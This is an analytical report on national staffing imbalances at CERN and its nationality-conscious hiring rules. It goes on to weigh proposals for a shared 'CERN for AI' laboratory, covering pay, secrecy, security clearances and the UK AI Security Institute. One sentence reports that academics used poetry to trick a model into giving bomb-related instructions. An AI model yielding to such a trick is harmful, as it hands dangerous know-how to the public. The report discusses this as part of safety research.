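For Germany this is (1.62 ÷ 20.15) × (1.75 ÷ 0.83), or about 0.08 × 2.1 = 0.17. German applicants were about twice as likely as the average applicant to get a job, but there were so few of them that Germany's return was still very low.

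| Country | Applicants | Share of applicants ÷ share of budget | Invited to interview | Selected | Return among recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2,771 | 1.44 | 3.8% | 1.15% | 2.0 |
| Italy | 1,460 | 1.03 | 4.0% | 0.82% | 1.0 |
| Switzerland | 1,313 | 2.33 | 1.8% | 0.46% | 1.3 |
| Britain | 619 | 0.28 | 6.5% | 1.45% | 0.5 |
| Germany | 228 | 0.08 | 7.0% | 1.75% | 0.2 |
| Netherlands | 65 | 0.10 | 7.7% | 4.62% | 0.6 |

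At the same success rate, Germany would have needed about 1,330 applicants to get a fifth of the jobs, nearly six times as many as it had.

The pattern is similar for the eight states that CERN now calls poorly balanced: Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. They paid half of the 2019 budget but supplied only 9 per cent of the applicants and 21 per cent of the people CERN selected. Selection was therefore already reducing the imbalance five years before the new hiring rules. CERN's boards may still have been biased against applicants from these states, who may be stronger on average than local applicants, so a fair board might have chosen even more of them. But the bias would have to be implausibly large to matter as much as the shortage of applicants.

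Refused offers don't explain the shortage of German staff either. CERN's progress report for 2025 leaves out refusals, but its statistics for 2019 include them. Seven of the 116 people selected that year turned CERN down, and none of the seven was German or British.

In most of the larger contributing countries, people apply to CERN if they live nearby or if it pays much better than employers at home. High wages at home may therefore explain why so few Germans apply. Countries with high wages tend to have low returns, while Greece and Portugal, where wages are much lower, have high ones. Switzerland is an exception. It ranked first for pay in the OECD's comparison but has a return of 2.08, probably because someone in Geneva or Lausanne can take a job at CERN without moving house. French and Swiss nationals together made up 29 per cent of all applicants in 2019.

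Austria doesn't fit this explanation. Its wages are high and most Austrians would have to move, yet its return is 0.99. Austria also weakens the theory that language keeps Germans away. Vacancy notices used to strictly require both English and French, which favoured French, Swiss and Belgian applicants. This requirement must have put some people off, but Austrians and Greeks faced it too.

Contacts inside CERN also help. Of the 112 staff members who arrived in 2019, 48 had already been at the laboratory in another role, 36 of them as fellows. Countries with many fellows therefore have an advantage. The table below shows each country's share of the people CERN selected between 2015 and 2019, at three career stages.

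| Country | Doctoral students | Fellows | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.1% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Italy | 20.9% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| France | 7.0% | 12.5% | 28.3% |
| Britain | 3.5% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Austria | 10.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Germany's share of doctoral students matched its share of the budget almost exactly. In five years CERN took on 74 German doctoral students but selected only 35 Germans for staff posts. Some of the students come back or stay on, and a website for Germans at the laboratory, CERN (2026), charts staff who were in the Gentner doctoral programme separately from other German staff. Young German researchers clearly know about CERN and are willing to live in Geneva. The prospect of a temporary post most likely discourages them later, when they can find well-paid permanent jobs at home. This fits the comment in CERN's survey that people over 35 wonder whether a temporary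 post is worth applying for.

Britain has the opposite pattern, with few doctoral students and a larger share of staff. More student places might lead to more British staff later, but would probably do little to increase the number of German staff.

CERN could remove some of the other obstacles cheaply. Evrard summarizes a survey in which nationals of under-represented countries asked CERN to advertise its existing benefits better, including school fees and family allowances, and to give more help with housing and relocation. The Staff Association argues that attractive salaries and benefits remain the best incentive. Higher pay would surely bring more German applicants, but CERN pays all nationalities the same, so it would bring more French and Italian applicants too. Germany's share would rise only if Germans responded more strongly than others. That is plausible, given the gap between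 pay at CERN and in Swiss industry, but raising everyone's pay is an expensive way to change the national balance.

### The warning about the next collider

For years the under-represented states mostly complained, but by 2024 some had begun to link the issue to funding. On 30 April that year Fabiola Gianotti, then Director-General, said that several of these states had openly told the Finance Committee and the Council what they wanted, and that their support for the Future Circular Collider, and for CERN's future more generally, might be "contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns". The presentation *Conscious hiring at CERN* (Purvis, 2024) opens with this quotation to explain why hiring had to change. Purvis, then head of personnel, described the effort as a top priority of CERN's strategy.

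Gianotti did not name the states. A government reluctant to pay for a very expensive collider might also use low personnel returns as an excuse, and be no more willing to support the project once they improved. Still, the states with the lowest returns include the two largest contributors, and CERN could hardly build the collider without them.

In theory, an international body may want a representative staff for three reasons, according to *Representative bureaucracy, international organizations and public service bargains* (Christensen, 2019). It may give states a share of administrative power in return for political and financial support. It may offer citizens of all countries equal access to jobs so that they regard it as legitimate. Or it may hire people from the communities it serves because they know local conditions.

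Local knowledge matters much less for running an accelerator than for running food aid or refugee camps. Equal access does not support the German complaint either, because German applicants did better than French ones in 2019. The remaining argument is that members should receive posts in return for their support. A paying member can legitimately want this, but it has little to do with fairness to individual applicants, and a French engineer could reasonably object to losing a post because of it.

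### How "conscious hiring" works

CERN introduced its new approach, "conscious hiring", in 2024, building on an earlier diversity plan. According to CERN's *25 by ’25 initiative*, the laboratory wanted by the end of 2025 to raise the share of women to 25 per cent and to reduce "nationality clusters", departments or groups in which one nationality made up more than 25 per cent.

However, breaking up clusters does not necessarily improve returns. If a group that is 40 per cent French hires a Greek engineer instead of another French one, the cluster shrinks, but Germany's return does not improve, and Greece's was already 2.61.

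The main rules for staff posts apply across the laboratory. Bello, in *Strengthening our diverse workforce while upholding excellence*, set them out as director for finance and human resources, and Purvis added some detail. A post goes through these steps:

1. The department decides in advance whether the post needs local knowledge, for example of legislation, or both languages from the first day. If the directors responsible agree, the post is exempt from all the measures.
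2. The vacancy notice no longer requires proficiency in both English and French on arrival. Candidates have to commit themselves to learning, and CERN offers some help.
3. The hiring department checks whether the longlist and the shortlist are diverse enough. If they are not, the head of department has to approve them.
4. The department must invite candidates from under-represented states to interview, and at most half of those it invites may come from over-represented states.
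5. The department checks the final choice as well. If it wants to add to an over-represented cluster at professional level, it needs the Director-General's approval.

The language change is smaller than it looks, because boards interviewed candidates for indefinite contracts in both English and French in 2024. A Dutch engineer who arrives without French still has to learn it within a few years to have a good chance of staying.

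Purvis showed example guidelines for selecting students, which managers could adapt. A manager lists the most suitable woman, the most suitable man and, if neither comes from a poorly balanced state, the most suitable candidate who does. A manager who can't find anyone suitable in one of these categories, or who prefers someone who is neither a woman nor from a poorly balanced state, must explain why in writing. The same applies to the two reserve candidates.

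The diversity officers of CERN's site and civil engineering department proposed going further, by using the list of three, with written reasons for any gap, for staff posts as well as for students. An officer would check the candidates at almost every stage, and the department would consider readvertising a post if too few nationalities applied. CERN as a whole did not require these measures.

The same department listed the eight poorly balanced states mentioned above and eight over-represented ones: Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Greece, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Spain is on neither list, so a Spanish candidate doesn't count towards the limit on interviews. In 2019, 47 Spaniards reached the interview stage, more than from any other country except France and Italy. A board that has to reduce its share of French candidates may therefore find it easiest to invite more Spaniards,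 which would not bring in more Germans.

### Is it a quota?

CERN says it applies neither quotas nor positive or negative discrimination. Bello argues that diverse teams do better work and that managers should actively consider good candidates from poorly balanced states, but only if they meet the standard of excellence. The Staff Association also opposes quotas and wants excellence to remain the main criterion.

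CERN is right that this is not a quota, since it reserves no posts, but its claim that nationality makes no difference to how it treats candidates is harder to accept. A manager needs the Director-General's approval to hire a French physicist into a largely French group, but not to hire a German. A busy manager choosing between two candidates of similar quality will probably pick the one who requires less paperwork.

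The limit on interviews would also have changed whom CERN interviewed in 2019. That year it invited 430 people, and 251 of them, or 58 per cent, came from the eight over-represented states. To bring that share down to half, it would have had to drop 72 of the 251, invite 72 more people from other countries, or combine the two. The limit applies to each post separately, so the actual number of changes would have been higher.

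This could lower the quality of recruits, but probably not by much for a post with 100 applicants. Suppose a board plans to interview four people, and the four best applications come from two Italians, a Frenchwoman and a Dane. The board has to replace one of the first three with someone who looked slightly weaker on paper. If all four were equally likely to turn out best at interview, there is a one in four chance that the board never meets the best candidate. Even then, CERN loses only the difference between that candidate and whoever gets the job. The loss could be large for a rare speciality in which only two or three people in Europe can do the work, and a department should ask for an exception in such cases.

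Besides slower hiring and the loss of good candidates, Purvis warned of tokenism, in which a board might invite someone from Norway only to satisfy the rule. This wastes the candidate's time and may harm CERN's reputation in the country it is trying to recruit from. The risk is greatest when a department already has an internal candidate in mind. Purvis urged colleagues to be honest about which posts were really open and to concentrate on those.

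CERN applies a strict nationality limit to some associate members, which pay a reduced contribution. According to CERN's *Experienced Professionals (Staff)*, it cannot currently consider applications from Croatian, Cypriot, Latvian, Lithuanian, Pakistani and Turkish nationals, because their countries have reached the ceiling in their membership agreements. The limit excludes even an outstanding Turkish engineer before anyone reads the application. This sacrifices competence more clearly than anything in nationality-conscious hiring, though it affects only a few posts. In 2019 CERN selected one person from Pakistan and one from Turkey.

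### The first results

In November 2025, a year after the launch, CERN's recruitment team told TREF, CERN's forum on employment conditions, that CERN had hired more staff, graduates and students from several poorly balanced states. Verth, who chairs TREF, said this was because outreach had led more people from these states to apply and a larger proportion of those applicants had got jobs. Bello had earlier reported significant increases in applicants from Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain.

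This is encouraging, but Verth's summary contains no numbers. CERN also took on an unusually large number of staff in 2025, and hiring more people overall tends to mean hiring more Germans, so changes in national shares would be more informative than changes in numbers. The improved success rate could also mean very different things for quality. Outreach may have brought in stronger candidates, boards may have started to favour candidates from these countries over others of similar quality, or boards may have become less strict.

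The diversity plan that ended in 2025 gives some idea of what to expect. Women's share of staff, fellows and graduates rose by 3.3 percentage points, to 24.7 per cent. It rose fastest among graduates and fellows, who turn over quickly, and Verth noted that change is naturally slower among staff. Verth described progress on nationality as harder to measure, although the clusters had become fewer and smaller. Germany's return slipped from 0.31 in 2021 to 0.30 in 2024, and Britain's from 0.51 to 0.49.

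Germany's return would improve slowly even if the policy worked very well. Suppose that from now on a fifth of all recruits were German, CERN replaced 6 per cent of its staff each year, and Germans left at the same rate as everyone else. After ten years Germans would make up about 12 per cent of the staff, a return of roughly 0.6. Governments will have to make major decisions about the next collider well before then.

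In May 2025 TREF set up its first working group, on national personnel returns, chaired by Verth and with most member states taking part. One of its tasks was to propose a definition of "balanced" returns. Governments had long complained about imbalance without agreeing on what balance would be. The obvious definition, a return of exactly 1 for every country, ignores where the laboratory is and who applies. Bello points out that a country can also have too many people in one category of personnel and too few in another.

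The group met four times and found that the difficulties differ from one member state to another. TREF approved the group's report on 18 March 2026. The report makes 15 recommendations, 12 for management and three for TREF itself. Verth said they were meant to encourage further reflection. In May management replied that it remained fully committed to improving the returns of under-represented states. It stressed attractive job offers and better promotion of vacancies in those countries, and promised to give TREF key statistics in October. Management emphasized increasing the number of applicants, and the 2019 figures suggest that a shortage of applicants is most of the problem.

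### Evidence from other international organizations

Political scientists have studied nationality in international organizations mainly through the United Nations. Their research covers what determines a country's share of the staff and whether a more varied staff performs better.

Researchers compared how fast each country's staff grew in 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, with and without one of its nationals as head or deputy head of the agency. They allowed for worldwide trends and for the country's size, wealth and education. Having a national in one of these posts raised the growth of the country's professional staff by about 4 per cent a year, so a country with 100 professionals would have about 104 after one year and roughly 120 after five. The researchers found no effect on support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally.

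These agencies formally appoint professionals on merit, yet the result suggests that political influence can change national shares. It doesn't show that the extra recruits were worse than the people they displaced. Part of the increase seems to have come through voluntary contributions. Countries with a national leading an agency gave more, and donors can often influence hiring for the programmes they pay for. This route should matter less at CERN, which gets most of its money from fixed contributions.

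The same researchers measured how concentrated each agency's staff was by nationality, by summing the squares of the national shares (the Herfindahl index). The index is 0.1 if ten nationalities each have a tenth of the staff, and 1 if everyone comes from one country. The researchers compared this index with performance scores for 14 agencies, based on assessments by five governments and a network of donor states. Agencies whose professional staff came from fewer countries tended to score lower, after allowing for their income, spending, age and independence and for disagreements among their members. The researchers regard this as only suggestive because they had so few observations.

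CERN's index is about 0.18, by a rough calculation from its 2019 budget shares and 2024 returns, and French staff account for three-quarters of the index. If every country had a return of 1, the index would be about 0.11. So if the UN result applied to CERN, balancing the returns would improve CERN's performance.

There are good reasons to doubt that it applies. Poor performance may cause the concentration, because an agency that performs badly may struggle to recruit widely. The researchers also used ratings from governments, including those of Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and a government may judge an organization more harshly if few of its own nationals work there. Most importantly, the scores measure how well agencies run aid, health and refugee programmes, and a mixture of nationalities may help far more with that work than with designing magnets.

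Eckhard and Steinebach (2021) tested whether countries with more qualified people get more posts. In *Staff recruitment and geographical representation in international organizations*, they combined staff data from 34 organizations with estimates of the supply of candidates in 174 member states. A larger supply of well-educated people made no difference to a country's representation, but countries with many people who had relevant work experience and knew the regions concerned were significantly better represented. They concluded that merit in the UN seems to mean experience and local knowledge more than formal education.

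This is a useful warning against treating every imbalance as favouritism, since countries can differ in how many suitable people they have. But it makes CERN's figures harder to explain, because Germany and Britain have many experienced particle physicists and engineers, and their institutes send more than 2,000 users to CERN between them. If representation depended only on the supply of relevant experience, both countries would be well represented on the staff. They lack people who want the jobs, which counts of qualified people do not measure.

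Neither the UN research nor Eckhard and Steinebach's work isolates the effect of a quota on scientific quality. That would require comparing how well recruits performed in similar posts, some filled under a nationality rule and some without one. CERN is in a better position than most to do this, because it rates all its staff every year and could compare people hired into the same kinds of job before and after 2024. Managers' ratings are imperfect, and collecting enough of them would take several years, but the comparison would be better evidence than anyone has now.

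### What a binding quota would have meant in 2019

Without such evidence, the applicant figures for 2019 at least give an idea of how a strict quota could affect the quality of appointments. If CERN had reserved the 116 posts in proportion to national contributions, Germany would have been entitled to 23. Only 228 Germans applied, and CERN interviewed 16 of them. It would have had to appoint all 16 and seven it had rejected on paper, or leave posts empty. The Netherlands would have been entitled to five posts, and exactly five Dutch applicants were interviewed. Britain would have been entitled to 18 posts and had 40 applicants interviewed, so its quota would have been demanding but perhaps workable.

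The calculation slightly overstates the case against quotas, because more Germans would apply if they knew that CERN had to hire 23 of them. But they would also need the right specialities. CERN advertised 124 vacancies that year, many of them for a particular kind of engineer or technician, and a team that needs a cryogenics specialist can't hire a good German accountant instead. Similarly, ITER received so few applications from India for staff posts that favouring Indian candidates at the selection stage could not have made much difference.

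A quota does least harm when there are many good applicants for each reserved post. At CERN, Germany comes closest to meeting this condition at the doctoral stage. In 2019 CERN selected 11 of the 17 Germans who applied for its doctoral programme, filling more than a fifth of that year's 51 places. None of the places were reserved for Germans. The difficulty is persuading more of them to apply again ten years later.

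## Proposals for a shared AI laboratory, and who would work there

People who call for a "CERN for AI" have usually written a lot about budgets, computers and membership, but little about who would employ the researchers. The comparison predates today's AI systems. In July 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that he envied physicists at CERN, who had thousands of colleagues and billions of dollars and shared their results with the world. He wanted a similar international mission to teach machines to read. He contrasted CERN with OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff.

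Leading AI companies now employ thousands of people, so a public laboratory would have to compete with them for researchers, whereas CERN has never had to compete for staff with companies that own better accelerators.

### What the plans offer researchers

In 2018 European researchers launched CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories that wanted a central "Hub" with computing on the scale of Google's. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* rules out permanent scientific staff. Researchers would come for limited periods and take what they learned back to their home institutions. A second CLAIRE summary adds fellowships for people at every career stage. euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal*, which puts the public cost at roughly €100 billion, similarly combines resident experts who run the equipment with researchers who stay for a fixed time. Both plans resemble CERN's user system.

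The first detailed discussion of a shared safety laboratory was *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), which compared four possible institutions, including an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. The project would recruit leading experts in AI and other fields and give them computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. Researchers at AI companies could hold dual appointments or advisory roles, so they would not have to leave their employers. Ho and colleagues wanted the project to publish its safety findings, but thought member states could own or license commercially valuable discoveries.

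The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, gives more practical detail on hiring. Its plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), covers general-purpose AI as a whole, with safety as one part. Programme Directors would run projects lasting five to seven years, each after a three-month trial in which they defend their ideas to outside experts. Most projects would fund work at universities, institutes and companies, whose researchers would stay where they are. Sensitive projects would have in-house teams, often in secure buildings. Companies could also contribute staff to a project, in effect on secondment, in return for part of the intellectual property.

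The closest governments have come to setting up a shared AI laboratory is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the European Commission launched in November 2025. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) calls it a virtual institute meant to be a "CERN for AI". RAISE has no central laboratory to recruit for. According to *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, the plan includes €600 million for time on large computers and €75 million for networks that train, keep and attract researchers. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

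| | CLAIRE Hub | AI Safety Project | CFG's plan | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers take part | Limited stays and fellowships | Recruitment by the project, with dual appointments for company researchers | In-house teams for sensitive work, partner institutions for the rest | Existing institutes, with jointly supervised PhD students and postdocs |
| Pay | No terms | No terms | Flexible enough to compete for top talent | No common terms |
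| Nationality | A focus on European researchers | Possible limits on membership | No nationality rules like those of earlier EU bodies, but limits on access to sensitive work | Institutes in the EU and associated countries |
| Security | No terms | Separate compartments for information, controlled access to models | Two tiers, with more vetting if AI becomes more dangerous | No staff vetting terms |
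| Publication | No terms | Public safety findings | Openness unless security requires secrecy | Results shared on a European platform |

RAISE is far from being a laboratory like CERN. For fundamental AI research, it offers a single grant of €17 million to a network of institutes. If a researcher costs €100,000 a year including overheads, the grant would pay for 170 person-years. CERN had 1,235 fellows and graduates in 2025 alone. Only four consortia applied for the grant. According to Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, one application was inadmissible and another ineligible, and the Commission chose one of the remaining two.

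In a submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations suggested that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of the Centre's larger plan. For now, though, RAISE mainly helps existing employers work together, so it is not a test of whether a shared laboratory would persuade leading researchers to move.

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, rather than a shared laboratory (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An oversight body would need skilled evaluators, but it could do without thousands of visiting researchers or its own basic science programme.

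### The case for copying CERN, and the case against

Science Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* puts the case for CERN as a precedent most strongly. It calls CERN "a proven blueprint for ambitious scientific collaboration", praises how its model spreads knowledge between institutions, and argues that Europe needs a real research centre and that the Commission's own initiatives fall far short.

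Ho and colleagues argue that each company has too little reason to pay for AI safety research because everyone benefits from safer AI, and that governments could jointly make up the difference. They add that an international project with enough computing power, engineers and model access might attract good researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. This matters for recruitment because a laboratory that only hired safety researchers away from companies would leave those companies with fewer without increasing the total number.

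The best argument against such a laboratory, found in the same paper, is that safety research may go better close to where companies develop their models, because researchers then understand the systems they are trying to make safe. Companies also need safety researchers on their own staff. Dual appointments are supposed to solve this problem.

The other main objection concerns access to models. In its summary of the paper, Google DeepMind (2023) warned that the project "could struggle to secure adequate access to the most capable models" from all the relevant companies. Google DeepMind is one of those companies, so its doubts are also a sign of how the negotiations might go.

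The argument about closeness is weaker for some kinds of research. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the example of academics in Italy who used poetry to trick a model into providing instructions related to bombs. People outside a company can find such weaknesses by using a model in the ordinary way. Ho and colleagues think that researchers can also develop tests of dangerous abilities through an API, which lets them use a model without having a copy of it. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but an older, less sensitive model is often enough.

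A shared laboratory could do useful work without the newest models, but it would have more trouble attracting people who specifically want to study them, as many of the best researchers probably do.

Petropoulos and colleagues doubt that copying CERN would work, despite the title of their plan. They write that the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" and look instead to ARPA, the American agency that gives programme managers unusual freedom to back risky projects. They also reject a treaty organization because governments would take too long to set one up. They prefer a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

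EuroHPC has been much slower to recruit. The European Court of Auditors reported that EuroHPC had hired only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues also blame unclear governance, and warn against repeating EuroHPC's restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements. They call those restrictions voluntary, but the EU regulation that created EuroHPC put its employees under the ordinary staff regulations for EU officials. Governments would have to write different terms into a new laboratory's founding law.

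JET and Fusion for Energy were also set up as joint undertakings, under the Euratom treaty. At JET, that legal form did not prevent unequal pay for the same work. A joint undertaking may allow flexible employment, but governments still have to agree on how to use that flexibility.

### Would it have anything that companies lack?

Physicists put up with considerable inconvenience to use CERN's accelerators because they cannot find anything comparable elsewhere. AI researchers would have less reason to accept such inconvenience at a shared laboratory.

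CFG's plan would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, an estimate from its 2024 report *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues). The average cost per year would be roughly seven times CERN's annual income. About €25 billion of the total would go on data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that buying and connecting some 5,000 advanced AI chips costs €400 million, or €80,000 per chip. At that price, €25 billion would buy about 310,000 chips. When Petropoulos and colleagues published the plan in early 2025, companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

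As proposed, the laboratory would have had one of the largest AI computing facilities in the world. But Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and companies have kept building since. By the time governments had agreed on a site and bought the chips, the laboratory would probably have been behind these companies.

The laboratory would also have to keep spending on computers. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the first ones would need replacing about a year after the initial three years of funding ended. A collider can attract physicists for decades. CERN's main one has been running since 2008, in a tunnel built for its predecessor. Governments would have to decide every few years whether to pay for new AI computers to keep attracting researchers.

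A shared laboratory might be able to give researchers access to several competing companies' models in one place. A safety researcher at one company cannot normally examine another company's unreleased models. Someone who wants to know whether a method for detecting deception works on every company's models, for instance, might find working at a neutral laboratory more useful than working at any one company.

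Studying companies' unreleased models would be hard to combine with dual appointments. If a Google DeepMind researcher took a part-time post at the laboratory and joined a team studying an unreleased OpenAI model, OpenAI would be showing valuable secrets to a competitor's employee. It would probably refuse, or insist on a team of full-time laboratory staff. Dual appointees could work on their own company's models or on older ones, but they would miss much of what made the laboratory worth joining. CERN's users raise this problem less because their universities are not commercial competitors in particle physics.

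Companies have been willing to share some resources with public research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Mistral and others made initial pledges to RAISE, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributions can include access to advanced models, computing capacity, software licences, data and training. These resources help scientists who use AI in their work, but access to a finished model is much less sensitive than access to its weights. The pledges also do not provide company researchers to staff RAISE.

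### What the jobs would pay

Public pay for AI research is fairly close to what international laboratories already offer. EMBL's 2019 group leader post was at grade 9, which starts at about €82,000 a year after tax. In its job advertisement *Sub Team Lead*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, offers £105,000 to £145,000 before tax to lead research on keeping AI systems under control.

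| | Before tax | After tax, per year |
|---|---|---|
| EMBL grade 9, minimum | | about £71,500 |
| AI Security Institute team leader, minimum | £105,000 | about £70,500 |
| AI Security Institute team leader, maximum | £145,000 | about £88,600 |

(The British figures use income tax and national insurance rates for 2025–26 and ignore pension contributions. The EMBL figure assumes €1.15 to the pound and leaves out family and expatriate allowances.)

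The two minimums are almost the same. EMBL's exemption from national income tax accounts for much of this, because a British employer has to offer about £105,000 for the employee to keep £70,500. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered a salary in the same range, £96,000 to £115,000, for a permanent post as *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*.

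Company pay is much harder to match. CERN managed to recruit in 2010 even though Swiss high-tech companies paid 41 per cent more after tax. A salary of about £214,000 at a British company would create the same gap with the institute's best-paid team leader. Senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn far more than that. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is an extreme figure from a competitor, and few researchers get such offers, but those who do are the kind of people a shared laboratory would want as leaders. Companies also pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, so people who leave early can lose much of their pay.

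CFG's laboratory might be able to afford competitive salaries. Employing 500 leading researchers at €1 million each per year would cost €500 million, or about 5 per cent of its annual budget. Governments would probably object less to the total than to paying each researcher several times as much as the head of a typical public laboratory. Engineers in the same building would also notice the difference in pay.

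The Noblemaire principle supports paying high salaries. If the United States joined, a laboratory that followed the principle would have to compare its pay with that of American AI companies. Governments can accept the principle and still vote against the pay rises needed to meet it, as they have at CERN. The AI Security Institute avoids raising everyone's pay by adding a technical allowance to the salaries of people with scarce skills. An international laboratory could do the same without breaking the rule of equal pay for equal work, since the allowance would depend on the job and not on nationality.

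Fixed-term contracts should put off fewer people in AI than in accelerator engineering, because AI researchers, like EMBL's biologists, have many possible employers. But someone who has spent five years examining unreleased models from three competing companies knows things that each would like to keep from the other two. The companies might therefore demand a waiting period before they could join a competitor, which would make the laboratory's jobs less attractive. Researchers who come from companies may also be unable to use what they learned there, because of confidentiality agreements.

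### Secrecy and visiting researchers

CERN's openness makes it easy to admit visitors. In a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the physicist John Ellis writes that CERN's refusal to do military work has been key to making it a global research centre. CERN has declined to collaborate with institutions involved in military research, but it makes an exception for institutes that keep their military and civilian researchers apart, in some cases with a fence across the campus.

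An AI laboratory might need similar restrictions within its own building. Research on how AI could defend computer networks can also help people attack them, so Petropoulos and colleagues would confine the laboratory's most sensitive projects to in-house teams with very little outside collaboration. Only countries that the founders trusted could become full members with access to those projects. Other visitors could work on less sensitive research, somewhat like CERN's users, but would be excluded from some of the most interesting work.

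Security clearances would also slow recruitment. The UK's AI Security Institute says that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more, though many of its jobs require no vetting. An international laboratory with the same rules could not give a newcomer from abroad a cleared post for two years. If it also had a nine-year limit on employment like EMBL's, a researcher who arrived from abroad would have to leave a year before qualifying for the highest clearance.

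Members could instead accept clearances issued by each other's governments. This would be much faster, but each government would have to trust the others' vetting, and a researcher whose own government was not a member would have no obvious way to get clearance.

Export controls can exclude visitors even from a laboratory that has no clearance system. American rules on "deemed exports" treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Research that scientists intend to publish is generally exempt, so a laboratory that published everything, like CERN, could invite people fairly freely. A laboratory that worked with controlled technology would have to check the nationality of everyone with access to it.

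Companies are secretive too, and may become more so. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the American government sponsor security clearances for people at AI companies and tell the companies how foreign intelligence services target their staff. It also recommends that companies employ vetting specialists. Someone deciding between a company and a shared laboratory may face restrictions at both. If the laboratory let its staff publish most of their safety research, it could offer more freedom than a company, which might partly make up for lower pay.

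### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest existing test of whether a public body can hire leading AI researchers. According to The Star, the idea came out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because the institute belongs to a single government, it doesn't have to satisfy member states or balance national shares.

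The AI Security Institute has hired well. It reported more than 100 technical staff while Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also mentioned colleagues who had come from Anthropic in an advertisement for researchers from junior to principal level.

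These people could presumably have earned more in industry, so some researchers will evidently accept a public salary for work they consider important. It is less clear how many would, because a list of former employers does not show what share of the staff came from leading companies, how senior most of them were, or how many others turned the institute down. A technical staff of 100 is also small compared with the workforce of a large AI company or the thousands of users at CERN.

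The AI Security Institute's rules probably help it recruit. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, whereas non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality requirements. The institute says its structure within government lets it operate like a start-up. Petropoulos and colleagues agree that it overcame bureaucratic obstacles quickly, and contrast it with the EU's AI Office, which struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical experts. Its London location may also help. Google DeepMind is based there, so researchers can switch between a company and the institute without moving house. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for its model transparency team, the institute asks for only three days a week in person.

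Company researchers would mostly work with the institute as outside collaborators. The team leader in the pay comparison would work with people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, who would stay on their companies' payrolls. Because they would not join the institute's team, this would avoid the two pay scales that caused so much trouble at JET. Each company could also decide how much time its people spend on joint work.

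The UK's AI Security Institute has obtained access to models from competing companies, which is what a shared laboratory would need most. In its review of 2025, the institute said it had tested more advanced systems that year than ever before. It also published a report on AI trends based on two years of tests, and signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. But companies give access to their models voluntarily. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute needs the companies' goodwill, and might lose some of it if it became their regulator.

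The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed often. Beaumont took over from Oliver Ilott, and Transformer saw the appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Leung became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

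Frequent changes in leadership do not necessarily mean that researchers are leaving. Leung stayed at the institute in a new role, and an interim director is supposed to be temporary. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed only eight openings, and at least four were general invitations to express interest, including one for research director. That is no sign of many empty posts, but a short list can also mean that an employer has little money for new staff. Turnover figures for researchers would be much better evidence.

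An international version would have to reproduce what has worked in London while satisfying several governments. It could copy the technical allowance and the open hiring of foreign researchers fairly easily. Getting access to models would be harder. An AI company that trusts British officials with an unreleased model might not trust a laboratory whose staff come from 20 countries. Even if it did, its own government might not allow it to share the model.
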